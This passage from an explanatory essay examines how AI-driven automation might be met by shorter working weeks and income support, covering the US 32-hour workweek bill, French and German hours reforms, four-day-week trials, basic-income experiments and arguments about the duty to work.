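| Employers' total weekly cost | $69,231 | $75,385 | $115,385 |

If hourly pay stays the same, sharing the work costs employers about 9% more than dismissing 40 people, and each worker's pay falls by 40%. If workers keep their full weekly pay, employers save nothing on labour and have no reason to buy the machines unless they can sell more.

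The table leaves out what unemployment costs everyone else. If each of the 40 dismissed people received $400 a week in benefits, taxpayers would pay $16,000 a week, far more than the $6,154 that employers save by not sharing the work at the old hourly rate. So work-sharing may cost the town less overall, even though each firm pays more.

Work is harder to share when jobs require different skills. If AI takes over clerks' work but not electricians', an electrician cannot hand two days a week to a former clerk until the clerk has trained, which takes years. Shorter hours also make training more expensive, because a country whose surgeons went from 40 hours a week to 24 would have to train two-thirds more surgeons to do the same number of operations. Tabarrok answers that AI is so general that it will probably make many people more productive, including people with few skills. That would spread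 the lost hours of work more evenly, but nobody knows yet how evenly.

### Ways to spread the hours

An overtime threshold makes long hours more expensive for employers. American law requires them to pay most hourly workers time and a half beyond 40 hours a week. If the warehouse pays its clerks $20 an hour, an hour of overtime costs $30. An hour from a new clerk costs about $24, including $4 for that clerk's share of fixed costs, so the firm saves money by hiring if it needs enough extra hours.

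Holidays are easier to enforce, and public holidays give people the same days off. The United States guarantees no paid holiday. *Sanders Introduces Bill to Guarantee Paid Vacation for U.S. Workers* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a bill that would give every full-time worker at least two weeks of paid vacation. Two weeks is just under 4% of the working year, and many Americans already get that much from their employers.

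A right to part-time work lets each person decide whether to work less. Since 2000 Dutch employees have been able to ask for fewer hours, and most employers need a serious business reason to refuse. Employees who cut their hours lose wages, though, and many cannot afford to. Far more Dutch women than men work part time, so the arrangement can also leave one partner doing the housework while the other pursues a career.

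Governments can also pay part of the wages that people lose when their firm cuts hours instead of jobs. Germany's scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, replaces 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents. A childless clerk whose hours and pay fall by a fifth therefore loses about 8% of take-home pay. The scheme suits a recession, when the lost work will probably return. Work lost to automation will not return, so a permanent subsidy would keep people at firms that no longer need them. A subsidy that shrank over two or three years could still give a firm and its staff time to settle on a shorter week.

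### The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act

On 8 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced a bill to lower the American overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32. Sanders presented it as a way to make sure that working families benefit from AI and robots. The United States has reduced the working week gradually before. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 began with a 44-hour week and reached 40 hours two years later, according to *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, published by Sanders's office.

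Bill Sponsor's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* (2024) reproduces the text of the previous version of the bill. At least 180 days after the law passed, the weekly overtime threshold would fall to 38 hours, then to 36 after a year, 34 after two years and 32 after three. Employers would also owe time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve, so four ten-hour days would cost them extra. The 2026 bill has the same main terms, according to Sataua's *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring* (2026).

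The ban on cutting weekly pay matters because, without it, a firm could offset a lower overtime threshold by reducing the basic rate. The clerk who earns $20 an hour makes $800 for 40 hours. If the threshold fell to 32 hours, the firm could reduce the basic rate to $18.18, pay time and a half for the last eight hours, and still get 40 hours for $800. If the ban works as its sponsors intend, the firm must instead pay $800 for 32 hours, which is $25 an hour. Eight more hours at time and a half would cost $300, making a 40-hour week 37.5% more expensive.

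The ban on reducing pay does not protect newly hired clerks, who have no earlier pay to reduce. Employers could also freeze everyone's wages. At 3% inflation, a frozen weekly wage loses a fifth of its value in about seven and a half years, which is the same loss as giving up Friday's pay.

The bill sets no limit on how long people may work, as Rep. Mark Takano's office (2023) explained about an earlier version. It covers "nonexempt" employees, who are protected by overtime rules and mostly paid by the hour. Takano's office reports in *Takano, Adams, Sanders Reintroduce Restoring Overtime Pay Act* (2026) that 8% of full-time salaried workers qualify for overtime on their pay alone, down from nearly 63% in 1975. The bill would therefore shorten hours for the warehouse clerks but do nothing for many managers and professionals, although chatbots can help with much of their work.

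Large unions back the bill, including the United Auto Workers and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation (Rep. Mark Takano's office, *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act*, 2026). But it has little chance of passing soon. The House sent it to committee on the day Takano introduced it (FastDemocracy, *HR 10323*, 2026), and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Axios had already judged such a proposal unlikely to get far (*The four-day workweek gets a new booster*, 2025). A similar bill in Washington State went to committee in January 2026 (LegiList, *HB 2611*, 2026). The idea has some support from the AI industry. OpenAI has suggested pilot programmes of 32-hour weeks with no loss of pay (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI proposes four-day workweek to share AI productivity gains*, 2026).

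### Chile, Mexico and Spain

Several other countries have gone further, usually starting from a longer week. Chile passed a law in 2023 that lowers its maximum week from 45 hours to 40 without a pay cut. The limit fell to 44 hours in April 2024 and 42 in April 2026, and will reach 40 in April 2028. In Mexico, where the limit was 48 hours, unions marched for a 40-hour week on International Workers' Day in 2025 (World Economic Forum, 2025). That December the government announced a plan to cut the limit by two hours a year from 2027, reaching 40 by 2030.

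Spain's government tried to cut the standard week from 40 hours to 37.5 with no loss of pay, but parliament rejected the bill in September 2025. Opponents argued that small firms could not afford it. Chile and Mexico are catching up with a standard that rich countries reached decades ago, so their success is weak evidence of how voters or employers would respond to a 32-hour week.

### Jobs and pay after European reforms

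Governments have often shortened the working week in the hope of creating jobs, on the reasoning that if five clerks each work eight hours less, the firm will need a sixth. Economists object that the amount of work is not fixed. If weekly pay stays the same, each hour of work costs the firm more, so it may raise its prices, sell less and need fewer people.

In the best-known test, France cut the standard week from 39 hours to 35, starting in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. Most workers kept their monthly pay, and the state reduced payroll taxes to help firms afford it. Officials estimated that the reform created about 350,000 jobs between 1998 and 2002. But the tax cuts made workers cheaper to employ and the economy was growing fast, so the shorter week itself may have created few of those jobs.

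Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá, in *The 35-Hour Workweek in France* (2008), used the two-year delay to compare people in large and small firms. Hourly wages rose in the large firms, more people took second jobs, and more people moved between employers. Total employment hardly changed. Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer (2009) compared Alsace-Moselle with the rest of France. The region has two more public holidays because it was once German, and employers there could count those holidays towards the reduction, so they had to shorten the week by about 20 minutes less. Employment in the region did no better or worse than elsewhere, but the difference in hours was so small that the study could easily have missed a modest effect on jobs.

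An earlier French reform did put people out of work. In 1982 the government cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39 and protected the weekly pay of workers on the minimum wage. In *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (2002), Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz compared people who had been working 40 hours with people who already worked 36 to 39. They estimated that between 2% and 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the change, with losses heaviest among minimum-wage workers. The later reform may have done less harm to employment because it included payroll tax cuts.

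German unions negotiated shorter weeks industry by industry from the mid-1980s. Jennifer Hunt, in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (1999), found that actual hours fell nearly as much as agreed hours, and that hourly wages rose enough to roughly maintain pay. Employment did not rise, and may have fallen. Cyprien Batut, Andrea Garnero and Alessandro Tondini (2023) studied five national reforms between 1995 and 2007, in Belgium, France, Italy, Portugal and Slovenia, and compared industries where many people had to shorten their week with industries where few did. They found no clear effect on employment, while pay and output per hour seem to have risen.

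These laws did poorly at creating jobs but fairly well at giving people time. Workers got several hours a week off and mostly kept their pay, and except in 1982 few seem to have lost their jobs. The cuts were small, though. Going from 40 hours to 32 would take off a fifth of the week, compared with about a tenth for going from 39 to 35, so employers would have to find much more money or efficiency.

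### Whether people were happier

*The Shorter Workweek and Worker Wellbeing* (Anthony Lepinteur, 2019) followed the same people through the French reform and Portugal's 1996 cut in the workweek from 44 hours to 40. Those whose hours fell became more satisfied with their jobs and their leisure.

Evidence from Asia is more mixed. Japan cut its standard week from 48 hours to 40 between 1988 and 1997, and South Korea began cutting its own from 44 to 40 in 2004, starting with the largest firms. Daniel Hamermesh, Daiji Kawaguchi and Jungmin Lee found in *Does Labor Legislation Benefit Workers?* (2017) that life satisfaction in both countries seems to have risen more among the people most likely to be affected. But Robert Rudolf found in *Work Shorter, Be Happier?* (2014) that Koreans liked their new hours better without being happier with their jobs or lives. He suspects that employers expected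 the same work in less time.

That would explain the disagreement. A clerk who has to move five days' goods in four days gains a free Friday but loses the breaks that made Monday to Thursday bearable. A law that limits hours doesn't limit how hard people work during them, and a firm that must pay 25% more per hour has a strong reason to ask for more work in each hour.

### Four-day-week trials

In 2018 Andrew Barnes, the founder of the New Zealand finance company Perpetual Guardian, gave all its employees a 32-hour week at full pay for eight weeks, provided they got as much done as before. They did, so the higher hourly pay cost the company nothing. New Labor Forum's *The Four-Day Workweek* calls this a costless reduction in working time. Later trials used the same terms, with employees receiving full pay for 80% of their previous hours in return for maintaining their output.

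The most careful study of these trials is *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (2025), by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues. They surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Britain and the United States before the change and after six months. They also surveyed 285 people at 12 companies that had kept their old hours. Burnout fell in the trial companies, and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved, while the comparison companies showed no such changes. People whose own week shrank by eight hours or more improved the most, which suggests that the time off itself helped. Much of the improvement was associated with better sleep, less tiredness and a feeling of being better at the job.

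The full set of trials covers 245 organisations and 8,700 employees in eight countries, and burnout fell for 69% of the employees, according to *Four Days a Week* (Goldberg, 2025), a review of Schor's book of the same name. The results do not seem to be due only to the novelty of the schedule, since the researchers also survey people after 12 and 24 months, as Schor (2024) told the Senate.

All the companies volunteered, and none were assigned at random. A firm whose staff waste hours in meetings has more to gain from a trial than an efficient one, so it is more likely to sign up. Employees also have a reason to give positive answers, because they know management will decide whether to keep the four-day week partly based on the results. The finding that output held up relies on companies' own assessments, as Boston College's *Pruning the Workweek* notes. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give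 you Fridays off*, reports that revenue at firms in a 33-company trial was 38% higher than a year earlier. That trial took place in 2022, so the comparison is with a pandemic year.

In the same trial, 42% of the employees said they would want a pay rise of 26% to 50% to go back to a five-day week, and 13% said no amount would be enough. These answers suggest that people get as attached to time off as Schor says they do to higher pay.

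A law would also cover workplaces that cannot do the same work in fewer hours. An office can cancel meetings, but a care home needs staff awake all night. If care assistants go from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay, the home has to hire a quarter more of them to cover the same shifts. Residents or taxpayers would pay for the extra staff. That expense may be justified, but a successful trial at a software firm doesn't show that a care home could avoid it.

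### Testing the figure of 35 million

Supporters of the American bill often cite an estimate that AI could let 35 million American workers, or 28% of the workforce, move to 32 hours within a decade. Schor repeated it in 2026 in an analysis for the Political Economy Research Institute, which Sataua cites. The figure comes from Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023), who published it in November 2023 for the British think tank Autonomy. Schor credits Autonomy in a book extract, Behavioral Scientist's *Americans Are Overworked. Could AI Change That?*

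The percentages imply different workforce sizes. If 35 million is 28% of the workforce, there are 125 million American workers. But Garcia and his co-authors also say that 128 million people, or 71%, could cut their hours by a tenth, which implies 180 million workers. The true number is roughly 160 million, so 35 million is about 22%.

Garcia and colleagues seem to make a second arithmetic mistake in a companion report on Britain, where they treat a 20% rise in productivity as enough for a 20% cut in hours. Someone on a 40-hour week who produces 20% more per hour can match their old output in 33 hours and 20 minutes. To match it in 32 hours, a 20% cut, they have to produce 25% more per hour.

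The estimate is still believable as a statement about what the technology could do. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) thought that language models could affect at least half the tasks of 19% of American workers, and models have improved greatly since. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI could automate at least half of the work in 42% of jobs. If AI cut the time needed for half of someone's tasks by 40%, it would save a fifth of their working week. Baily and Kane (2026) consider the effect on productivity so far uncertain but see signs of faster growth to come.

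Current savings are also half the target in total. If 22% of workers each saved a fifth of their time and nobody else saved any, the total saving would be 4.4% of all working hours, and American workers reported saving 2.2% in early 2026. But the reported savings are spread over many more people.

The weak point is the assumption that workers get all of the productivity gain, and get it as shorter hours. In Senate testimony titled *AI's Potential to Support Patients, Workers, Children and Families*, Schor (2025) calculates that the United States has used less than 8% of its productivity growth since 1973 to shorten hours. Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France used between 25% and 38%, and Britain 13%. At the American rate, a 25% rise in productivity would take about 43 minutes off a 40-hour week. Even at the highest European rate, the week would be nearly 37 hours.

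Employers' plans do not suggest that this will change by itself. A technology chief quoted in Lichtenberg's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026) had cut a task from eight hours to two and looked forward to getting 20 hours' worth of work as a result. Autonomy accepts the point, writing in its paper of "an opportunity and not a destiny" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions*).

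### Full employment and more leisure together

The labour lawyer Ewan McGaughey (2018), in *Will Robots Automate Your Job Away?*, argues that countries need not choose between jobs and leisure. In McGaughey's view, unemployment results mainly from laws that let the owners of capital hold back investment, and technology is a minor cause at most. When the Second World War ended, 42% of British workers were in the forces or war production and had to find other work, yet unemployment stayed between 1.2% and 2.7% until 1971. Cars put most American horses out of work over 45 years, but McGaughey notes that people, unlike horses, can make laws. McGaughey would have the law guarantee full employment, keep investment steady, and give workers votes in their companies and pension funds.

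In a shorter article for a London School of Economics blog, McGaughey adds that with stronger unions Britain could have a three-day weekend and triple its paid holidays to 84 days within a decade. A reader objected that people would have to accept a much lower standard of living. This is a good objection to the ten-year timetable, but a weaker one to the goal itself. A full-time British worker on the legal minimum holiday of 28 days works about 1,860 hours a year. On a four-day week with three times as many weeks off, that would fall to about 1,130. To produce as much as before, Britain would need to raise output per hour by about 65%, or 5% a year for ten years. Its productivity has grown by less than 1% a year since the 2008 financial crisis. At 2% a year, the change would take about 25 years.

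The post-war example is also better evidence for full employment than for leisure. Families had gone for years without new houses, cars and washing machines, and firms hired people to make these goods. Nobody knows whether demand would be as strong after automation. McGaughey dismisses the theory that very low unemployment speeds up inflation, but many central bankers still hold some version of it and would probably raise interest rates in response.

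The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, makes a similar case with less legal machinery. Even if AI raised productivity far more than most economists expect, Baker argues, Americans could keep their jobs by working less, as others already do. By Baker's figures Americans average 1,800 hours a year, Canadians 1,690, the French 1,500 and Germans 1,330. (The German average is low partly because so many Germans work part time.)

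Baker imagines productivity rising by a third and concludes that 150 million workers could go from 1,800 hours a year to 1,200. That would take a 50% rise. With a rise of a third, the same output needs 1,350 hours from each worker, about as many as Germans work now. That could be a 30-hour week with seven weeks' holiday, instead of the twelve that Baker promises. This is still a large gain in free time, so the mistake does not affect the main point. Baker also calls the problem simple, but that is true only of the total number of hours. The hours also have to be cut from jobs that other people can share, and employers have to raise hourly pay by a third if nobody is to lose income.

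### Do shorter hours need automation, or cause it?

Where people waste time at work, a law that shortens hours can turn some of that time into leisure without any new machines. Offices in the four-day-week trials, for example, freed up time by cutting meetings. Further cuts in hours will reduce output unless productivity rises.

Hours laws also push firms quite hard to automate. If weekly pay stays the same when the week falls to 32 hours, each hour of labour costs a quarter more. The worker who cost $47,366 a year in the earlier comparison with a machine would cost about $59,200 for the same hours, while the machine cost at most $48,400. No plausible change in tax write-offs would favour the machine as much. McGaughey welcomes this kind of pressure, citing research that links stronger labour rights to more innovation and higher productivity.

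American farming shows that a shortage of labour can lead employers to adopt machines. In 1964 the United States ended the *bracero* programme, which had brought in nearly half a million Mexican farmworkers a year at its peak. The government hoped that farmers would raise wages and hire Americans. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, found that wages rose no faster in the states that had relied on Mexican workers than in other states. Farmers there bought machines, such as tomato harvesters, or grew less of the crops that needed picking by hand. A law that cut each worker's hours by a fifth would also leave employers short of labour, though losing hours is different from losing workers.

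For someone who wants more leisure, this pressure may be better than a subsidy for machines. A subsidy pays the firm whether or not the clerks get time off, whereas an hours law shortens their week first and leaves the firm to find the cheapest way to adapt. The law also costs the government little, unless the government compensates employers. Autonomy proposes combining the two through "automation hubs" that would help firms adopt AI under agreements with unions to shorten hours.

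However, a law that shortens hours does not control what firms automate. When labour becomes more expensive, firms have more reason both to buy software that covers the missing hours and to replace a clerk altogether. Lowering the threshold by two hours a year, as the American bill would, gives firms time to choose software that fits around their staff and lets legislators stop if too many people lose their jobs. A clerk who loses their job gets no benefit from a 32-hour week and needs another source of income.

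## Income for people who work less or not at all

Most people of working age live mainly on wages, so automation gives them free time without financial security unless they receive its gains in some other way, such as through dividends or government payments.

People who keep their jobs may lose income too, because a firm won't pay someone much more than a machine would cost for the same work. Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant once machines can do it for less than it costs to keep a person alive. People could still find jobs, but not ones that paid enough to live on. If the cost of machines halved every two years, as the cost of computing roughly has, the $46,000 machine from the earlier comparison would cost under $10,000 a year within about four and a half years. Software might get cheaper that fast, but a robot that lifts boxes will not, because much of its cost is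 motors and metal.

Wages may also collapse and then recover. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, AI quickly automates many office tasks while other tasks stay hard to automate. Too many people then compete for the remaining work, and wages recover only when firms have built enough new equipment to make labour scarce again. Many families could not wait long for that recovery. The median American family's net worth equals about two years of income, according to Korinek and Juelfs, and for many families much of it is the value of their home.

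### From needing to work to not working

Korinek and Juelfs use a simple model to work out when a person should work at all. Besides wages, the person may have an outside income, T. Working every available hour would earn w a year, and staying alive costs c₀. If the person works a share ℓ of the available time, their consumption (c) and well-being (U) are:

c = wℓ + T

U = u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ)

The function u gives the value of consumption above the survival level, and v gives the value of free time. As before, extra money is worth less to richer people, and extra free time is worth less to people who already have plenty of it.

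If w + T is less than c₀, the person cannot survive even by working all the time. Someone with a higher wage but an outside income below c₀ can survive, but only by working. When outside income rises above c₀, the person could live without a job but may still choose to work for the extra money. They will do so as long as w is higher than this threshold, known as the reservation wage:

v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

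The numerator is the value of the first bit of free time the person would give up, and the denominator is the value of an extra dollar to someone living on outside income alone. As outside income grows, an extra dollar is worth less, so the threshold rises. Once the threshold reaches w, even an hour of work a week would leave the person worse off than not working.

Suppose survival costs $10,000 a year. The person has 80 hours a week to divide between work and leisure, for fifty weeks a year, and values a 1% rise in free time as much as a 1% rise in consumption above the survival level. The model then gives these working weeks:

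| Hourly wage | No outside income | $12,000 a year | $30,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 45 hours | 39 hours | 30 hours |
| $10 | 50 hours | 38 hours | 20 hours |
| $2 | Cannot survive | 30 hours | 0 hours |

If automation cuts a person's hourly wage from $20 to $10 and they have no other income, they work five more hours a week and earn $25,000 a year instead of $45,000. If the wage falls to $2, they cannot survive. But with an outside income of about $25,300, they would be as well off in the model as when they earned $45,000, because they would no longer have to work 45 hours a week. Compensation can therefore cost much less than the lost wages.

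This result assumes that the job gave the person only pay. When Korinek and Juelfs account for the enjoyment or meaning people find in work, some people need more than their old wage to make up for losing the job, and for others no sum is enough. They suggest that most employees would accept less than their wage, citing a Gallup report that nearly 85% of employees worldwide, and 65% in the United States, are not engaged at work. The report is weak evidence for this, because a bored cashier may still value the company of colleagues.

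In an ideal version of the model with many people, everyone gets the same income, and the most productive people work the longest hours. A surgeon would then be worse off than a clerk who had stopped working. No real government could do this, because surgeons would have a reason to hide how productive they were. Any workable scheme has to let people who work keep a good part of what they earn, which limits how much it can pay people who don't.

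### Basic income

A basic income would raise everyone's income from sources other than work by the same amount. People could keep all of it while earning wages, whereas many existing benefits shrink as the recipient earns more.

The share of capital income needed to fund a basic income depends on how much of a country's output goes to the owners of capital, meaning machines, software, buildings and land. Suppose output is $80,000 a year per person and the government pays everyone, including children, a quarter of that, or $20,000. If capital earns 40% of output, capital income is $32,000 per person and the payment takes 62.5% of it. If automation raises capital's share to 70%, capital income is $56,000 and the payment takes about 36%. Automation therefore makes a basic income easier to pay for out of capital income, but it also makes more people need one.

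These percentages make the payment look more affordable than it is, because owners must spend part of their income replacing worn-out equipment. In the United States, replacement takes about a sixth of output, which would leave a little under $19,000 of the $32,000, less than the payment itself. At a capital share of 70%, $36,000 would remain even if replacement took a quarter of output, and the payment would take about 56% of that. A basic income of this size would therefore need taxes on wages too, at least until capital's share had grown a great deal. Many households would get back in payments roughly what they paid in extra tax, so the net transfer would be smaller than the total paid out.

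Korinek and Juelfs accept that a large basic income does not yet make much sense. In 2022, paying every American $1,000 a month would have used up nearly all of the federal government's revenue, and benefits aimed at poor people did more good per dollar. That advantage shrinks if most people need support. Korinek and Juelfs recommend starting with a small payment and tying its size to the part of national income that does not go to labour.

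A payment set at 10% of capital income per person would start at $3,200 a year. If output per person doubled to $160,000 and capital's share rose to 70%, the payment would reach $11,200 without new legislation. If AI turned out to matter less and capital's share stayed the same, the payment would grow with the economy. This is a sensible way to prepare for an uncertain future, but it would respond slowly to a crisis. If wages collapsed in two years, $3,200 would not cover many people's rent, and the government would still need good unemployment insurance.

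### Public funds and private shares

People could also receive income from owning part of the capital, instead of relying on payments funded by taxes. At present, ownership is narrow. Korinek and Juelfs report that 47% of American families had no money in the stock market in 2019, even through a pension fund. Only 15% held shares directly, and half of those held less than about $25,000 worth.

In a public ownership fund, the government holds shares on everyone's behalf and pays out some of the returns. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed one in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Large companies would hand over 2.5% of their value each year in shares, landowners would pay a similar tax in cash, and every adult citizen would receive a yearly distribution. A fund that took 2.5% of a company's shares each year and kept them would own about 22% of the company after ten years. The scheme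 spreads risk well, because the public automatically gains if AI companies become very profitable and loses little if they do not.

A public fund large enough to pay everyone an income takes a long time to build. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, it would need $500,000 per person to pay everyone $20,000 a year. Norway has saved its oil revenue since the 1990s. Its fund is one of the world's largest, worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 per Norwegian, and Norway spends the returns on public services rather than paying them out. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from an oil fund, but the payment was only $1,606 per person in 2019.

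Governments can also give shares directly to individuals. The American tax law of July 2025 puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 5% return after inflation, that would be worth about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which is far too little to replace a wage. Owners of shares can also sell them. In the early 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people who needed money sold them cheaply to investors who became very rich. Rules against selling would prevent this, but would also stop people from using the money in an emergency.

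A basic income can start soonest, because a government can pay it from the next year's taxes. Ownership offers more in the long run, because a fund or a personal account can keep paying without a new tax every year. A legislature could combine the two by paying a small basic income now and putting part of the proceeds of a tax on AI or robots into a fund.

### What people did with $1,000 a month

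The largest recent American trial suggests that people use a guaranteed income to take some extra free time, though not very much. The non-profit OpenResearch recruited 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. It gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years and the others $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the $1,000 group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the $50 group, and that their partners cut their hours by about as much. People in the $1,000 group were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job.

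Participants also kept detailed diaries in a phone app. Recipients' leisure rose more than any other use of their time. They spent no more time on childcare, exercise, job-hunting or self-improvement, and not noticeably more with friends. Vivalt and colleagues point out that people who give up pay for leisure must value it highly.

In the earlier model of working hours, with σ at 1.5, an outside income equal to a quarter of a person's pay shortens the week by about 10%. The extra $950 a month was nearly a quarter of what comparison households lived on, but total hours in recipients' households fell by only 5%. One likely reason is that the payments were temporary. Another is that many low-paid jobs have fixed hours, and 44% of the participants who had jobs at the start would have preferred to work more or less than they did. Much of the extra free time therefore came from people going without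 a job, and the average spell out of work lengthened from 7.8 months to 8.6. This is a poor way to distribute leisure, because one person gets a month without work while others get no extra time off.

The effect on work may also depend on age. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on employment reports no significant effect among recipients over 30, while those under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job. The trial found no clear rise in education, though some of the younger recipients may have been studying instead of working.

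### The German and Finnish experiments

From June 2021, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen gave 107 people in Germany €1,200 a month for three years. They were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had modest incomes. In *Basic income and labor supply* (2025), Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues compared them with 1,580 similar people and found no effect on employment. Recipients reported working about 1.3 hours a week less, and about 3% moved to part-time work, though a shift that small could be chance. German law gives many employees a right to ask for shorter hours, which may help explain why recipients did not have to leave their jobs to get more time.

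They also seem to have used their time differently from the Americans. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues report in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (2025) that each week recipients spent 1.3 more hours with friends and slept 1.2 to 2.5 hours more. That is more time than they took off work, so they must have cut back on something else too, unless some of the estimates are wrong. They saved about a third of the money and gave away 7% to 8%.

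The two trials had different effects on well-being. American recipients were happier during the first year, but the difference then disappeared. In Germany, life satisfaction and mental health improved throughout the payments, and most of the gain remained 18 months after they ended. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the Germans gained more because each had full control of the money, whereas an American payment often had to support a household of about three. Germany's nearly universal health insurance may also have helped. These explanations are plausible, but neither trial tested them. The German trial's results also need to be repeated because they come from only 107 people.

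In an experiment in 2017 and 2018, the Finnish government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in place of their usual benefit. They no longer had to look for work, and they kept the payment if they found a job. Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues explain in *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* that recipients who stayed unemployed were no richer than before. The experiment therefore shows little about how people respond to extra income, but it does show what happens when a government stops requiring unemployed people to look for work.

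Recipients of the basic income did not work less. Their employment hardly changed in the first year, and in the second they worked 6.6 days more than the comparison group. That year, however, the government tightened the rules for everyone else on unemployment benefit, so it is hard to say what caused the difference. The result is reassuring for people who want to abolish conditions on benefits, but disappointing for those who expected a basic income to get the unemployed back to work.

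### What these trials leave open

A permanent payment would probably reduce work more than a temporary one. People who know the money will stop in three years have good reason to keep their jobs, because they will need the wages later. In both the American and German trials, the effects on work seem to have faded as the payments neared their end. But standard theory implies that recipients should save about 90% of a three-year payment, and the American recipients spent nearly all of it. People on low incomes may therefore spend temporary money much as they would permanent money, even if they are more careful about giving up a job.

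Alaska's dividend is useful evidence because it is permanent and goes to nearly everyone. Bernhard and colleagues cite a study by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, which found that the dividend had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. But we can learn little from a dividend of one or two thousand dollars a year about how people would respond to $20,000.

A national scheme would also have effects on the wider economy that did not occur when a charity paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million. If millions of people worked less, employers might have to raise wages, and landlords might raise rents because tenants could pay more. The government would have to fund the payments through taxes, and higher taxes on wages would reduce what people take home for each hour of work.

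People who received money in the trials could not change everyone else's habits. Someone with Wednesday off will find their friends at work and few clubs meeting during the day. If the whole town had Wednesday off, the day might be worth more to each person, and people might choose to work less than they did in the trials. The trials also gave people money on top of ordinary wages, while employers still wanted their labour, so they cannot show how people would live on a basic income after wages had collapsed.

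### Must people contribute?

Many people share Rawls's view that it is unfair for people who could work, such as those who surf all day off Malibu, to live off those who do. Rawls suggested counting the surfers' extra eight hours of leisure a day as equal in value to the income of the worst-off full-time workers. On that view, the surfers have already received their share as free time.

One objection to giving people an income without work is based on reciprocity. In *The Civic Minimum* (2003), the political philosopher Stuart White argues that people who willingly share in what others produce owe a productive contribution in return, if they are able to make one. He adds that they owe this in full only if their society is reasonably fair. Someone who can choose only between degrading jobs may owe less than someone who turns down good ones.

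In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defends giving an income to people who choose to surf rather than work. He imagines two equally talented people: Crazy, who works hard for a high income, and Lazy, who prefers to take it easy. They have equal claims to the land because neither made it. If Crazy wants to farm more than half, Lazy can fairly ask for rent. That rent gives Lazy an income without working, but it is payment for a fair share of the land, so Lazy isn't living off Crazy's effort. Van Parijs applies the same reasoning to inherited wealth, technology and jobs. Many jobs pay more than is needed to attract someone willing and able to do them. He regards the extra pay as a kind of rent on a scarce asset, which the government can tax and share with everyone.

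This is a good argument for sharing the value of land but a weaker one for sharing the value of jobs. Lazy gives something up by letting Crazy use the land only if Lazy could have used it, so a surfer who would refuse every job gives up nothing when someone else takes one. White can also point out that rent from land and inheritance would not feed the surfer without farmers and lorry drivers, though this point becomes weaker as machines take over that work.

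In the earlier example of a town where 100 people share 2,400 hours of work a week, if one person surfed instead of working, each of the others would have to work about 15 minutes more a week. If better machines cut the total to 400 hours, they would have to work less than three minutes more. But if half the town surfed, the others would each have to work eight hours a week instead of four.

Rawls's rule also becomes harder to defend as the working day gets shorter. If the standard day were two hours, a surfer would have only two more hours of leisure than someone who works, and it would be odd to count those hours as worth a whole income.

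The work left after automation may be the kind that nobody wants. If machines did everything except night shifts in care homes, the average person would do very little work, but care assistants would still work nights. They could fairly complain about healthy people who could take a turn and never do. High pay would answer much of that complaint, because people could then choose the night shift to earn more than those who don't work. A government could also pay an income on condition that people work, study or look after someone.

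Korinek and Juelfs oppose such conditions in the long run, partly because people disagree about which activities benefit society. Officials might count a choir but not a surfing club. A job guarantee, under which the government offers work to anyone who wants it, avoids some of this difficulty by letting people contribute without forcing them to. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner describe a trial in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl in *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026). Nearly every long-term unemployed person who was offered a guaranteed job there took it. The scheme's net cost to the public was about €220 a month per participant, while participants' incomes rose by €153. The high take-up suggests that many people who live on benefits would rather contribute, though unemployed people in one small town may have little in common with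 people who choose not to work.

Giving people money does not seem to make them value work less. OpenResearch found that people who received $1,000 a month came to see work as more important, both for individuals and for society.

If machines eventually did all the necessary work, the duty to contribute would lapse, because a surfer would no longer be living off anyone's labour. The owners of the machines could still object that they had saved the money or designed the software. But that objection is about property, and it applies equally to the surfer and to a former clerk who would love to have a job. Van Parijs's reply also applies, since every new machine relies on centuries of knowledge that its owners inherited for free. Korinek and Juelfs add that governments can tax unexpected gains from technology without discouraging investment, because investors were not counting on those gains.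 This works well once, but if a government did it every few years, investors would come to expect the tax.

### Power without work

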